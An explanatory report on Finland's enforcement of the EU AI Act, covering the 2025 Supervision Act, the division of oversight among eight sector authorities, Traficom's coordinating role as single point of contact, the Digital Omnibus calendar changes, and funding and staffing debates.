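# Finland's implementation of the EU AI Act and Traficom's coordinating role

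## What did the EU AI Act require Finland to set up?

Finland divides enforcement of the EU AI Act among existing authorities, each of which supervises AI in its own field. The Finnish Transport and Communications Agency (Traficom) coordinates their work and acts as the country's single point of contact. Act 1377/2025 on the supervision of certain AI systems (the Supervision Act) created this arrangement and took effect on 1 January 2026, five months after the EU's deadline.

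The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and authorities in every member state directly, without national parliaments first having to turn it into domestic law. A Helsinki firm that sells recruitment software therefore finds its duties in the Act itself, but the Act does not specify which Finnish agency may inspect the firm or the Finnish procedure for fining it. The Finnish Government's bill HE 46/2025, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle EU:n tekoälyasetusta täydentäväksi lainsäädännöksi* (2025), explains that national legislation is needed because each member state has to name its supervisors and give them the powers that the Act presupposes. The bill also identifies other areas where the Act leaves states a choice, including remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their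 faces) and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's guidance.

### What the AI Act regulates

The strictness of the Act's rules depends mostly on what a system is for. The strictest rules are the bans in Article 5, which prohibit, for example, social scoring systems and employers' use of AI to read the emotions of staff at work. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine prohibited practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025. The ninth, which covers "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, became illegal on 2 December 2026.

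Below the bans come high-risk AI systems, which are legal but have to meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. A system can end up in this class by two routes:

- Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of those laws, or is itself such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. AI in a surgical robot is the Commission's example.
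- Annex III lists sensitive uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that sorts job applications belongs here. So do systems for distributing social security benefits, which the Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Government submits to Parliament legislation to implement the first phase* (2025) gave as an example when the bill went to Parliament.

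Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer duties.

A third group of systems is subject only to transparency obligations, under Article 50. A customer-service chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The Act imposes hardly any duties on most other AI systems, such as spam filters.

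General-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform many different tasks and that other products build on, such as the model underneath a chatbot, fall outside this ladder. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The makers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces these duties (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Finland had to set up supervision of AI *systems*, the finished applications, but not of the models themselves.

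### The authorities

*Article 70*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A notifying authority designates and monitors notified bodies, the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems that are on the market or in use. One of the market surveillance authorities must also serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and regulators in other member states.

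Article 70 allows a member state to assign the work to one authority or several, "in accordance with the organisational needs of the Member State", provided that they act independently and impartially. Finland therefore did not have to spread the work over many agencies. Authorities need adequate money, technology and infrastructure, and enough permanent staff with in-depth knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, product safety and the relevant standards. The article sets no minimum headcount or budget, but each state has to review its needs every year and report to the Commission every second year on whether the resources are sufficient.

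Finland had to do all this by 2 August 2025. A state that failed to designate a market surveillance authority by then could face a formal infringement procedure, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page.

Market surveillance is the EU's ordinary way of policing goods, and it is much older than the AI Act. An authority takes a toy or a phone charger from the shop, tests it, and can order the seller to fix or withdraw it. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, extends the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, 2019/1020, to AI systems by treating every AI system as a "product". It also adds powers specific to AI. Authorities get full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the data sets that the provider used to train, validate and test it. They can demand the source code, but only if they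 need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and if testing and documents have proved insufficient. Anyone who has grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them.

Finland already divided market surveillance among several sector authorities, each responsible for its own goods. Tukes, the Finnish Safety and Chemicals Agency, checks toys and lifts, for instance, while Traficom checks radio equipment. The Market Surveillance Act (1137/2016) gives these authorities common powers. The Finnish Government proposed to add AI supervision to this system by bringing the new law and its authorities within the scope of the Market Surveillance Act.

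For some systems that was close to the only option, because Article 74 limits the freedom that Article 70 seems to grant. The extent of the limits depends on the type of system.

For high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, the default supervisor is the authority that already supervises the product. For example, the authority that checks lifts also checks the AI in them. A member state may choose another authority "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination with the sector authorities. Similarly, when a financial institution, such as a bank, uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, the financial supervisor is responsible unless the state identifies another authority and ensures coordination.

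Article 74(8) is stricter because it has no exception for "appropriate circumstances". It covers the Annex III uses in law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes, as well as biometric systems that serve those purposes. For these, a state must choose either its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions of Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's data protection directive for the police, which include independence. Finland could therefore choose the Data Protection Ombudsman, its existing data protection authority, or set up a second body with equal guarantees.

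Article 74 does not specify an authority for AI in schools, recruitment, critical infrastructure and most public services, or for the prohibited practices and the transparency obligations, so Finland had to choose those authorities itself.

### The penalties

Article 99 obliges member states to lay down penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". It also fixes the upper limits of the fines, which appear in *Chapter XII*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act (the institute is a non-profit organisation that follows AI policy). For a company, each limit is a sum in euros or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

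| Infringement | Fixed sum | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million | 7% |
| Most other duties, including transparency | €15 million | 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million | 1% |

For small and medium-sized companies, the *lower* of the two figures applies. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is therefore €700,000 for a small company with a turnover of €10 million, compared with €70 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion.

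Under the Act, each member state must decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, which is sensitive because many of the Annex III uses are public services. Each state may also let courts or other bodies impose the fines, as long as the effect is equivalent. In Finland, a sanctions board with several members imposes the heaviest fines. States had until 2 August 2025 to set their penalty rules, the same deadline as for setting up the authorities.

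### The calendar, before and after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of those stages. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The table compares the original dates with those in the amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

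| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices; AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| National authorities and penalties; duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency obligations; start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 | unchanged, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
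| At least one national regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on nudification and child abuse material systems | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recitals of the Omnibus give two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards companies need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. There was some truth to the second reason. In June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found the designation of authorities clear in only nine of the 27 member states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Finland's law had by then been in force for almost six months.

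Under the new calendar, the largest part of the Finnish supervisors' work has yet to begin. Since August 2026 they have been able to enforce the prohibitions, the transparency obligations and the rule on AI literacy. The high-risk rules for systems such as recruitment software and exam scoring apply only from December 2027, and many systems will be exempt at first. If a system of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before that date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

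The Omnibus also narrowed the Annex I rules. AI used only for convenience or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also removed machinery from Section A of the annex, and corresponding AI requirements are to apply to machine builders through the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028.

### What moved to the AI Office

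The amendments moved some supervision from national authorities to the EU's AI Office. The 2024 text already gave the office powers over AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The amended Article 75 gives the office sole authority over these systems and extends that authority to systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. The office also takes over supervision of AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

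The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot from a company that trained its own model. If a Finnish software firm builds a customer-service bot on another company's model, the Finnish authorities supervise it, unless the bot is built into one of the very large platforms. The Finnish authorities also supervise deployers, so a Finnish employer that uses the big company's chatbot answers to them for that use. Where the AI Office is competent because the same company developed both the model and the system, the European Parliament and Council still left several fields to the member states, including AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

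In its Omnibus proposal, the European Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 15 of whom it could reassign internally, and expected costs in the member states to fall correspondingly. National authorities must still assist with inspections on their territory of the systems moved to the AI Office's supervision, with help from the police if necessary.

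The change also gave the single points of contact the job of forwarding national authorities' requests to the AI Office. A Finnish authority that has well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement in a system the AI Office supervises can no longer pursue the provider itself. It can send the office a reasoned request setting out the facts and the provisions concerned, but must do so through Traficom. The AI Office then has four months to tell Traficom whether it will act, and must give reasons if it declines.

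## Which authority supervises which AI systems, and what does Traficom do?

The Supervision Act (*Laki eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta*, 2025), published in the statute collection Suomen säädöskokoelma, names eight market surveillance authorities. Section 3 divides the high-risk AI systems among them, section 4 covers the prohibited practices and section 5 covers the transparency obligations. Section 3 identifies most fields only by their numbers in the annexes of the AI Act. Tukes, for instance, gets points 4, 5, 7 and 10 of Annex I, Section A. So the table replaces the numbers with products and uses, using *EU:n tekoälyasetus* (2026), a guide to the amended AI Act from Teknologiateollisuus, the Finnish technology industry's trade association.

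| Authority | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tukes | Lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, equipment for explosive atmospheres, most toys, protective equipment for consumers; safety components in water supply and part of gas supply | AI that controls the dosing of chemicals at a waterworks |
| Customs | Toys that existing toy safety law places under Customs | An AI toy that Customs checks on import |
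| Traficom | Radio equipment and recreational craft; safety components in road traffic and critical digital infrastructure; transparency obligations outside high-risk systems | AI that controls the traffic lights at a junction |
| Finnish Supervisory Agency | Cableways and protective equipment for work; public benefits and services; emergency calls | A system that ranks emergency calls by urgency |
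| Fimea, the Finnish Medicines Agency | Medical devices and laboratory diagnostics | Software that looks for tumours in scans |
| Energy Authority | Safety components in electricity, heating and the gas networks | AI that disconnects part of a power grid after a fault |
| Data Protection Ombudsman | Prohibited practices; biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes; some credit scoring | Software that watches for cheating in an exam |
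| Financial Supervisory Authority | Life and health insurance; credit scoring by the firms it supervises; benefits from unemployment funds and pension institutions | A model that sets the price of a life insurance policy |

Finland followed the AI Act's default for products, so the authority that already supervises a product also supervises the AI in it. Protective equipment has two supervisors. Tukes supervises helmets sold to cyclists, and the Finnish Supervisory Agency, as the occupational safety authority, supervises helmets that workers wear on building sites. Section 3 of the Supervision Act divides machinery in the same way, but the Digital Omnibus has since removed machinery from Section A of the AI Act's annex, so that part of section 3 refers to an entry that no longer exists. Cars, aircraft, ships and trains belong to Section B of the annex, where the requirements come mainly from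 transport law. Traficom deals with AI in vehicles as Finland's transport authority, not under the Supervision Act.

The Data Protection Ombudsman is the sole supervisor for six of the eight areas of sensitive use in Annex III. Three authorities share each of the other two, critical infrastructure and essential services, and which one is responsible can depend on who uses the system. For example, the Finnish Supervisory Agency supervises a high-risk system that the Social Insurance Institution, Kela, uses to decide on unemployment benefits, but the Financial Supervisory Authority supervises one that an unemployment fund uses for the same purpose.

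Section 4 makes the Ombudsman responsible for supervising all of Article 5, including the new ban on nudification apps. Section 21 lists the practices that can lead to a fine, but the list predates that ban and does not include it.

The division also matters under Finland's legislation on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products. Traficom generally supervises these products, but according to Digital Watch's *Finland proposes rules for EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the authorities in the table supervise high-risk AI systems. They may therefore also have to check those systems' cybersecurity.

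### Eight authorities or fifteen?

The Data Protection Ombudsman's office described the Finnish system in January 2026 as a decentralised one with 15 regulators, as the regulatory news service MLex reported in *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU's AI Act takes effect* (2026). The higher number most likely includes the authorities that protect fundamental rights. The law firm Hannes Snellman (2026), in its *AI Act* overview, lists eight of these:

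- the Data Protection Ombudsman
- the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman
- the Ombudsman for Equality
- the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal
- the Chancellor of Justice
- the Parliamentary Ombudsman
- the Occupational Safety and Health Administration
- the Consumer Ombudsman

Finland has eight market surveillance authorities and eight rights authorities, 15 in total because the Data Protection Ombudsman is on both lists. A stricter count would give 14, because the Finnish Supervisory Agency now acts as the occupational safety authority.

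The rights authorities continue to apply existing laws on matters such as discrimination and consumer protection, and the AI Act gives them access to documentation on high-risk systems when they need it for that work. They do not check whether an AI system meets the AI Act's technical requirements. The Supervision Act lists the eight authorities that can order a company to change a high-risk system.

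### Traficom's roles

Traficom has several jobs under the Supervision Act, with different powers in each.

Section 6 makes Traficom the single point of contact. In that role it organises cooperation between the market surveillance authorities, the rights authorities and the separate contact point for ordinary market surveillance. It also keeps in contact with EU cooperation bodies and supervisors in other member states. Other Finnish authorities can get expert support on AI systems from Traficom, which may matter most to agencies that rarely deal with such systems. Traficom and the other market surveillance authorities report Finland's fines to the Commission every year.

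To do this, Traficom has the right to obtain the information it needs from the market surveillance authorities and the sanctions board, free of charge and even if it is confidential. Traficom may pass on to the Commission any information that its work as contact point requires. Its right to obtain information does not cover authorities that are only on the fundamental-rights list, although it must cooperate with and support them.

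The Act does not let Traficom give another supervisory authority instructions, take over its case, change its decision or make it open an investigation. If two authorities disagree about which of them is responsible for a system, Traficom can bring them together and offer its view, but section 6 does not let it settle the matter.

Traficom supervises AI systems in radio equipment, recreational craft, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, as well as compliance with the transparency obligations. Under Section 5, however, the authority that supervises a high-risk system also supervises its transparency. In its own fields, Traficom can inspect systems and order corrections under the Market Surveillance Act. It can also back an order with a conditional fine, which the company pays only if it disobeys.

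Traficom is also a notifying authority, but only for AI in radio equipment and recreational craft. Testing companies apply to it to become notified bodies for these products. Fimea handles applications for medical devices, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health handles those for cableways and protective equipment, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment handles those for the remaining products and biometric systems. The accreditation service at Tukes certifies that applicants meet the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies.

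The sanctions board works in connection with Traficom, which appoints the board's chair. The members must act independently, and Traficom, like any other supervisor, can only propose a fine to the board.

The AI Act is one of several EU digital laws that Traficom coordinates. In slides from May 2025, Traficom (2025) listed its new roles as digital services coordinator, single point of contact for AI, and data coordinator. *Tulevaisuuden viranomaisuus* (2025), another Traficom slide deck from that month, included accessibility supervision and the regulatory sandbox among Traficom's proposed AI tasks. Under the Supervision Act, the authority that supervises accessibility law also checks accessibility requirements in high-risk products, regardless of which authority supervises the AI. The Supervision Act does not include the sandbox, which needs a separate bill.

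### The Ombudsman as assessor and supervisor

Most providers of Annex III systems can assess for themselves whether a system meets the requirements, but a notified body may have to examine biometric systems before they go into use. When a police, immigration or asylum authority intends to use a biometric system, section 11 makes the Data Protection Ombudsman the notified body. Unlike a private testing company, the Ombudsman does not have to apply to a ministry for this status.

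The Data Protection Ombudsman is the market surveillance authority for biometrics, law enforcement and migration, and is also one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights. If the police buy a facial recognition system, the Ombudsman may have to assess and approve it, then supervise its use, and later investigate a complaint that it should never have been approved.

Finland had to combine these roles because Article 43 of the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority for these fields to serve as the notified body. The arrangement keeps sensitive police systems away from commercial testers, but the office then has to judge its own earlier approval, and the Supervision Act names no other authority to take over in that case.

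Under Section 28, a party can ask for a review of a notified body's decision and then appeal to an administrative court. This partial check is likely to help a provider whose system has failed the assessment more than a person who thinks the police are using a system that should have failed. The Ombudsman can also give parts of the assessment to outside experts, who then have the same criminal liability as public officials. The experts could provide technical knowledge the office lacks, but the Ombudsman still makes the decision.

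### Credit scoring at a bank and at another lender

If a bank uses an AI system to estimate whether loan applicants will repay, the system falls under Annex III, which covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. The bank could not avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that the score only prepares a decision for a loan officer. Teknologiateollisuus points out that the exception for preparatory tasks does not apply to systems that profile people.

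The Financial Supervisory Authority supervises the system because it already supervises the bank that uses it. It also sends the European Central Bank the information that Article 74 requires about supervised banks. The Data Protection Ombudsman still supervises how the bank handles personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so both authorities may contact the bank about the same score.

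If a lender outside financial supervision buys the same software, Section 3 assigns the system to the Data Protection Ombudsman. The Ombudsman covers only the remaining lenders, because the Financial Supervisory Authority's share includes both banks and other financial market firms listed in the law on that authority. A lender therefore has to check its status under that law to know who supervises its AI.

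If the software company sells to both customers, section 3 as worded seems to give its product two supervisors, and the Act does not make either of them the lead. They could reach different conclusions about the same documentation. Traficom could usefully coordinate them but could not impose a common answer. The problem is still some way off, as the high-risk rules do not yet apply to credit scoring.

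### An AI safety component in a lift

Suppose a manufacturer installs AI that detects a person between the lift doors and stops the doors from closing. If the component protects passengers and EU lift legislation requires an outside assessment, the system is high-risk under Annex I. Tukes supervises it, as it already supervises the lift.

A notified body must assess the component before the lift goes on the market. If the body is Finnish, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment designates it after the accreditation service at Tukes certifies its competence. Traficom has no part in the assessment or the supervision, though Tukes could ask it for expert support.

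AI that only predicts where passengers will be waiting and sends an empty lift there to save time would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The manufacturer therefore has to consider both the AI's purpose and the effects of its failure.

### A customer-service chatbot

A Finnish software company builds a chatbot on another company's model and sells it to an online shop. The bot answers questions about deliveries and returns, so it is not high-risk. Article 50 requires the software company, as the provider, to design the bot so that customers learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Traficom supervises compliance with that duty and would normally question the software company first, rather than the shop.

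If the shop uses ChatGPT instead, the AI Office supervises the provider, for two reasons. OpenAI developed both the model and the chatbot, and the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million users, and OpenAI reported a monthly average of 159 million in the EU, according to *Digipalvelusäädös alkaa suitsia tekoälypalveluita* (2026) from the researchers' association Rajapinta. Anthropic's Claude is below that threshold, but the AI Office also supervises it because Anthropic makes both the chatbot and its underlying model.

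The supervisor can also change when an existing chatbot gets a new task. If an employer's chatbot starts to screen job applicants, it becomes a high-risk system, and the Data Protection Ombudsman takes over its supervision, including its transparency obligations. A chatbot that starts to decide who qualifies for a public benefit would normally move to the Finnish Supervisory Agency.

### Supervision during 2026

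Traficom published its guidance, *More transparency now required when AI is used* (2026), on 20 August 2026, less than three weeks after the transparency obligations began to apply. It noted that companies and other operators had already asked many questions. The guidance advises organisations to identify where they use AI, work out which duties apply to them and build the notices and labels into their usual procedures. People must get the information no later than their first contact with the system or content.

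Operators can choose how to label AI-generated material as long as their method meets the Act's requirements, but Traficom recommends the Commission's guidelines, code of practice and icons. AI-generated material that is not realistic enough to pass as authentic needs no label, and operators do not have to notify Traficom when they leave one out.

Members of the public who suspect an infringement can report content or services to Traficom. It advises them to look for a label before reporting, then consider whether the content could give a false impression of a real event, person or statement, and if necessary ask the producer how it was made. Public reporting works well for finding conspicuous deepfakes, but less well for finding missing machine-readable marks, which an ordinary viewer cannot see.

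Jenni Koskinen, a director at Traficom, told the news agency STT that the agency's first aim is to advise operators and give them a chance to correct their conduct. Traficom will assess each suspected infringement individually, according to the STT story in Demokraatti, *EU sääntelee jatkossa myös poliitikkojen tuottamaa tekoälysisältöä* (2026). The rules mostly do not apply to private individuals, but they cover professional posts by influencers and politicians. They can also apply to AI-written information from ministries and rescue services. Traficom can ask a ministry to correct the text, but the Supervision Act does not allow the sanctions board to fine the ministry.

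By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no enforcement decision or fine by Traficom under the transparency rules. They had also reported no AI Act decision by the Data Protection Ombudsman, though such a decision might not reach the news. Four months is a short time for a complaint to lead to a formal decision, particularly when the supervisor starts with advice. Providers of older generative systems also had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, so Traficom could not enforce that duty against them before then.

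## Why did Finland divide supervision, and can the authorities afford it?

Finland divided AI supervision mainly because its authorities already knew their own products and fields, and no single agency knew them all. Many authorities therefore had to build up AI skills at once, and the Government gave them no new money for this when the system started. Traficom later asked for extra funds, but the Government's spending plan of April 2026 included none.

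### The Government's comparison

While preparing the bill, the Finnish Government compared the divided model with giving all market surveillance of AI to one authority. The AI Act's default for products and Finland's existing organisation of market surveillance both favoured division. The Government expected every authority to need AI skills eventually, and thought the authorities could acquire these in an orderly way while preparing for their new tasks.

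The Government thought the main advantages of a single authority were that it could gather AI expertise in one place and would probably interpret the Act more uniformly. The product authorities could still have contributed their knowledge through cooperation, but the Government doubted that this would be enough in fields with detailed rules of their own, such as medical devices. It also expected that specialists would have to move from the existing authorities to the central one.

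Its main example was a lift with an AI safety component. Tukes supervises lifts, so a separate AI authority would have to inspect the lift alongside Tukes. The two would have to agree, perhaps case by case, on who was responsible for what. The manufacturer would have to deal with both, depending on which part of the lift it needed advice on.

The divided model does not fully avoid this problem. Traficom (2024) pointed out in its response to the consultation on the draft bill that several of the EU product laws in Annex I often apply to the same product. A toy with a wireless connection, for example, falls under both the toy rules and the radio equipment rules. If its AI is high-risk under both, Tukes and Traficom could each supervise it, giving the manufacturer two supervisors, like the lift manufacturer in the Government's example.

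The Government also considered the whole task too large to add to an existing agency, so centralising supervision would have meant founding a new one, with substantial initial and running costs. If that agency had later proved too rigid as AI spread, closing it and redistributing its work would have added further costs. The Government's comparison is a good argument for using existing expertise, but it does not show that the divided model is cheaper, because the Government put no figure on these costs.

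### Three candidates for sole supervisor

The Government looked most closely at Tukes, Traficom and the Data Protection Ombudsman. Tukes and Traficom had experience of market surveillance. This would have helped them most with AI in products, and less with uses such as recruitment or exam scoring. Tukes also said it had no experience or expertise in AI.

The Ombudsman's office already supervised how AI systems handle personal data, but it had never done market surveillance. It told the Government that it could supervise systems that rely heavily on personal data. Many systems, such as AI at a waterworks, do not. The Government concluded that no existing authority had the expertise to supervise everything.

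Finland did centralise some of the work by having the Ombudsman enforce all of the Act's bans. It had considered letting each authority enforce the bans in its own field, but prohibited practices can occur in any sector, including those that none of the authorities covers. The Ombudsman would also have to check the use of personal data in many of these cases anyway.

The Government saw a similar risk of gaps in the transparency obligations, which also apply to ordinary chatbots and AI-generated art. Tukes did not seem a natural choice because it concentrates on physical products, nor did the Ombudsman, because transparency does not always involve personal data. Traficom already supervised online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, where the labelling of AI-generated content also matters. Finland's division of supervision therefore mostly concerns high-risk systems.

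### The dispute over the contact point

The same three authorities were candidates for the single point of contact. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, had recommended in its Statement 3/2024 that its members take the role. The Finnish Government replied that the Ombudsman's office was not a contact point under any other law, although it already cooperated with other authorities in similar ways.

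Tukes ruled itself out because it hosts the contact point for ordinary market surveillance. That contact point has to be independent of the supervisory authorities, whereas the AI Act requires its own contact point to be one of them. Traficom already coordinated supervision under the Digital Services Act and was about to take on similar work under the EU's Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products. The Government expected this experience to be useful for AI as well.

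This is a reasonable argument for a role that is mostly organising cooperation and passing on information. It does not address whether the coordinator should be an authority that specialises in people's rights. The Board's recommendation also favoured its own members.

### Coordination without the power to direct

The Government received 116 responses to its consultation in late 2024. Several respondents supported the divided model, while others wanted supervision handled by one authority or a few. Respondents also worried that the authorities would interpret the Act differently from one another. The Government kept the model but gave the contact point an explicit duty to coordinate the other authorities. It also extended Traficom's expert support to the authorities that protect fundamental rights.

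According to the Government, this duty makes Traficom responsible for ensuring that the authorities interpret and enforce the Act uniformly. However, Traficom cannot instruct them, so it has no power to impose uniformity.

Advice may often be enough. The Energy Authority and Tukes both told the Government that they lacked the necessary AI expertise, so they have good reason to listen to an agency that has it. Advice is less likely to resolve a disagreement between authorities with strong expertise of their own, such as the Ombudsman and the Financial Supervisory Authority. Fimea, the medicines agency, warned that it would need its own AI specialists for systems that diagnose and treat patients, even if Traficom provided some central support.

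The sanctions board makes practice more uniform because it decides all the fines, but it can act only when a supervisory authority proposes one. If one authority regularly proposes fines and another handles similar cases with advice, the board will never see the second authority's cases. Each authority also decides for itself when to order a company to correct a system. Consistency therefore depends largely on whether the authorities consult Traficom and whether Traficom has enough experts to help them.

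Some respondents wanted to turn the contact point into a joint centre of expertise or a national service point for companies. The Government left these ideas for later. It wanted companies to get advice from the authority that knows their field, although Traficom can publish general guidance.

Parliament's Commerce Committee heard similar disagreements and summarised them in its report on the bill, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 18/2025 vp* (Talousvaliokunta, 2025). Several experts supported the divided model because it would avoid overloading one authority, use sector expertise and make it easier to involve industry. Others called it expensive and administratively heavy. The committee sided with the Government and expected sector expertise to make supervision efficient and agile, but it gave no cost comparison either.

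### Spain and Czechia

Most member states were still planning their supervision systems when the Finnish Government compared them. Spain had already founded a dedicated agency, AESIA, the first AI supervisor in the EU. According to preliminary information in the Finnish bill, AESIA would handle market surveillance and serve as the contact point, while Spain's health and labour authorities would keep their own powers.

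Czechia plans to give AI supervision to an existing agency, the telecommunications office ČTÚ, an approach the Finnish Government considered impractical. The Czech industry ministry estimates that this will require at least 24 new posts and more than CZK 207 million (roughly €8 million) up to 2028, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026).

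The Czech staffing estimate is little more than half the Finnish one, although Czechia has nearly twice as many people. This gives some support to the experts who called the Finnish model expensive. However, the two figures are not fully comparable, because the Czech one covers only ČTÚ and dates from after the EU had moved some supervision to the AI Office. The Czech model is also untested in practice, as the government had yet to discuss the bill in early November 2026, more than a year after the EU deadline.

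### What the authorities said they needed

The Finnish estimates date from December 2024 and cover the following five years in person-years (one full-time employee's work for a year). The table shows the annual need once supervision is fully operating. The Finnish Supervisory Agency's figure combines the estimates of the three bodies whose AI tasks it took over.

| Authority | Person-years | What it told the Government |
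|---|---|---|
| Traficom | 14 | It needed more staff above all for the contact point, transparency and the sanctions board |
| Tukes | 8 | It expected much more AI in toys and consumer machinery |
| Data Protection Ombudsman | 6 | It knew AI from data protection work but needed substantial resources for its new role |
| Finnish Supervisory Agency | 6 | Its predecessors expected rapid growth of AI in health and social care |
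| Financial Supervisory Authority | 4 | It planned to rely mainly on existing resources |
| Customs | 3 | It needed one person-year for laboratory work and two for product safety decisions |
| Fimea | 2.5 | It needed its own specialists in medical AI |
| Energy Authority | 2 | It had not yet come across AI in its supervision |

These figures add up to 45.5 person-years, one more than the Finnish Government's total of 44.5. The government estimated the annual cost at about €4.8 million, including about €4 million for staff. Building up the system would cost about €1.9 million more, including spending on information systems and training. None of these figures includes the regulatory sandbox.

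The Finnish total is far above the European Commission's 2021 estimate of 1 to 25 person-years per member state. The Government pointed out that the Act had changed since then, for example in how it classifies high-risk systems. The divided model probably also explains part of the gap, because eight authorities each need some AI staff. The authorities made the estimates themselves and may have estimated high because they hoped for funding.

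The estimates are uncertain because the Government had hardly any information on how many high-risk systems were on the market or in development. It expected the authorities' work to result in no more than three fines a year. Traficom estimated that testing one high-risk system would cost €150,000 to €200,000. It allowed about €1 million for such tests in 2027–2029, enough for five to seven systems.

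### Starting without new money

The Government nevertheless requested no extra money for AI supervision in the 2025 budget. The authorities were to begin by making existing work more efficient and moving resources to the new tasks. Most supervision was not due to start until August 2026 or August 2027, and the Government expected to have a better idea of what the authorities needed once they had some experience.

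This was also the general policy of Finland's finance ministry. In its comments on a parallel bill for the EU's Data Act, the ministry repeated that authorities given new tasks should, as a rule, drop old ones or do them more efficiently (Valtiovarainministeriö, 2025).

The decision conflicted with another part of the Government's plan. The Government hoped that advising companies early would reduce the need for enforcement later, but acknowledged that the authorities lacked the resources to give enough advice.

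The future supervisors told Parliament's Commerce Committee that they would struggle to do the work without extra resources. The Transport and Communications Committee and the Education and Culture Committee also called for adequate resources. The Commerce Committee agreed that the costs were an investment in Finland's AI capability, but it supported the bill without making new money a condition. It recommended reviewing the authorities' needs as they gained experience.

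The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, which gives some authorities more time than others. Tukes benefits most because the rules for AI in products now apply only from August 2028. Traficom gains much less because it has already begun its work as contact point and on transparency, which were among the tasks it most needed staff for. The Ombudsman cannot wait either, because the bans already apply.

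### Traficom's budget since then

Traficom considered itself mostly well prepared for its new AI and data tasks at the start of 2026. But it warned in its annual accounts, *Liikenne- ja viestintäviraston tilinpäätös 2025*, that pressure on resources was a significant risk to how much of the work it could do and when.

The 2026 state budget gave Traficom €88.8 million for operating costs. The figure was about €102 million before the Government's savings programme, according to the agency's written statement to Parliament, *Liikenne- ja viestintäviraston lausunto Valtioneuvoston selontekoon julkisen talouden suunnitelmasta vuosille 2027-2030* (Traficom, 2026). Traficom received some additional money for accessibility supervision, pay and tasks it took over in a regional administration reform. The list of additions its finance director presented to Parliament contains nothing for AI (Korhonen,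 2026, *Lausunto VNS 3/2026 vp Julkisen talouden suunnitelma vuosille 2027-2030*).

For 2027, Traficom requested €2.9 million for its tasks under the AI Act and the EU's data legislation. This was part of a request for about €12 million in permanent funding, mostly for cybersecurity. The agency called the funding absolutely necessary, but the Government included none of it in its April 2026 spending framework, which sets limits for the coming years' budgets. The Government also planned to reduce Traficom's operating funding to about €86.2 million in 2027. The framework is only a plan, and Parliament decides each year's budget separately.

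Traficom also earns about €145 million a year from services such as driving licences and permits, but it is not allowed to spend that income on its other statutory tasks. At the start of 2026 it had €19 million unspent from earlier years, and it has set aside €11 million of this for one-off projects and technology. The remaining €8 million could cover a temporary shortage but could not fund salaries in the long term.

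Traficom had estimated that AI supervision would cost €1.73 million a year from 2027, or about 2% of its planned operating budget for that year. The agency could probably cover this if AI were its only new task, but it is also cutting its operating costs by about a fifth, replacing only some of the staff who leave, and taking on new work in data and cybersecurity.

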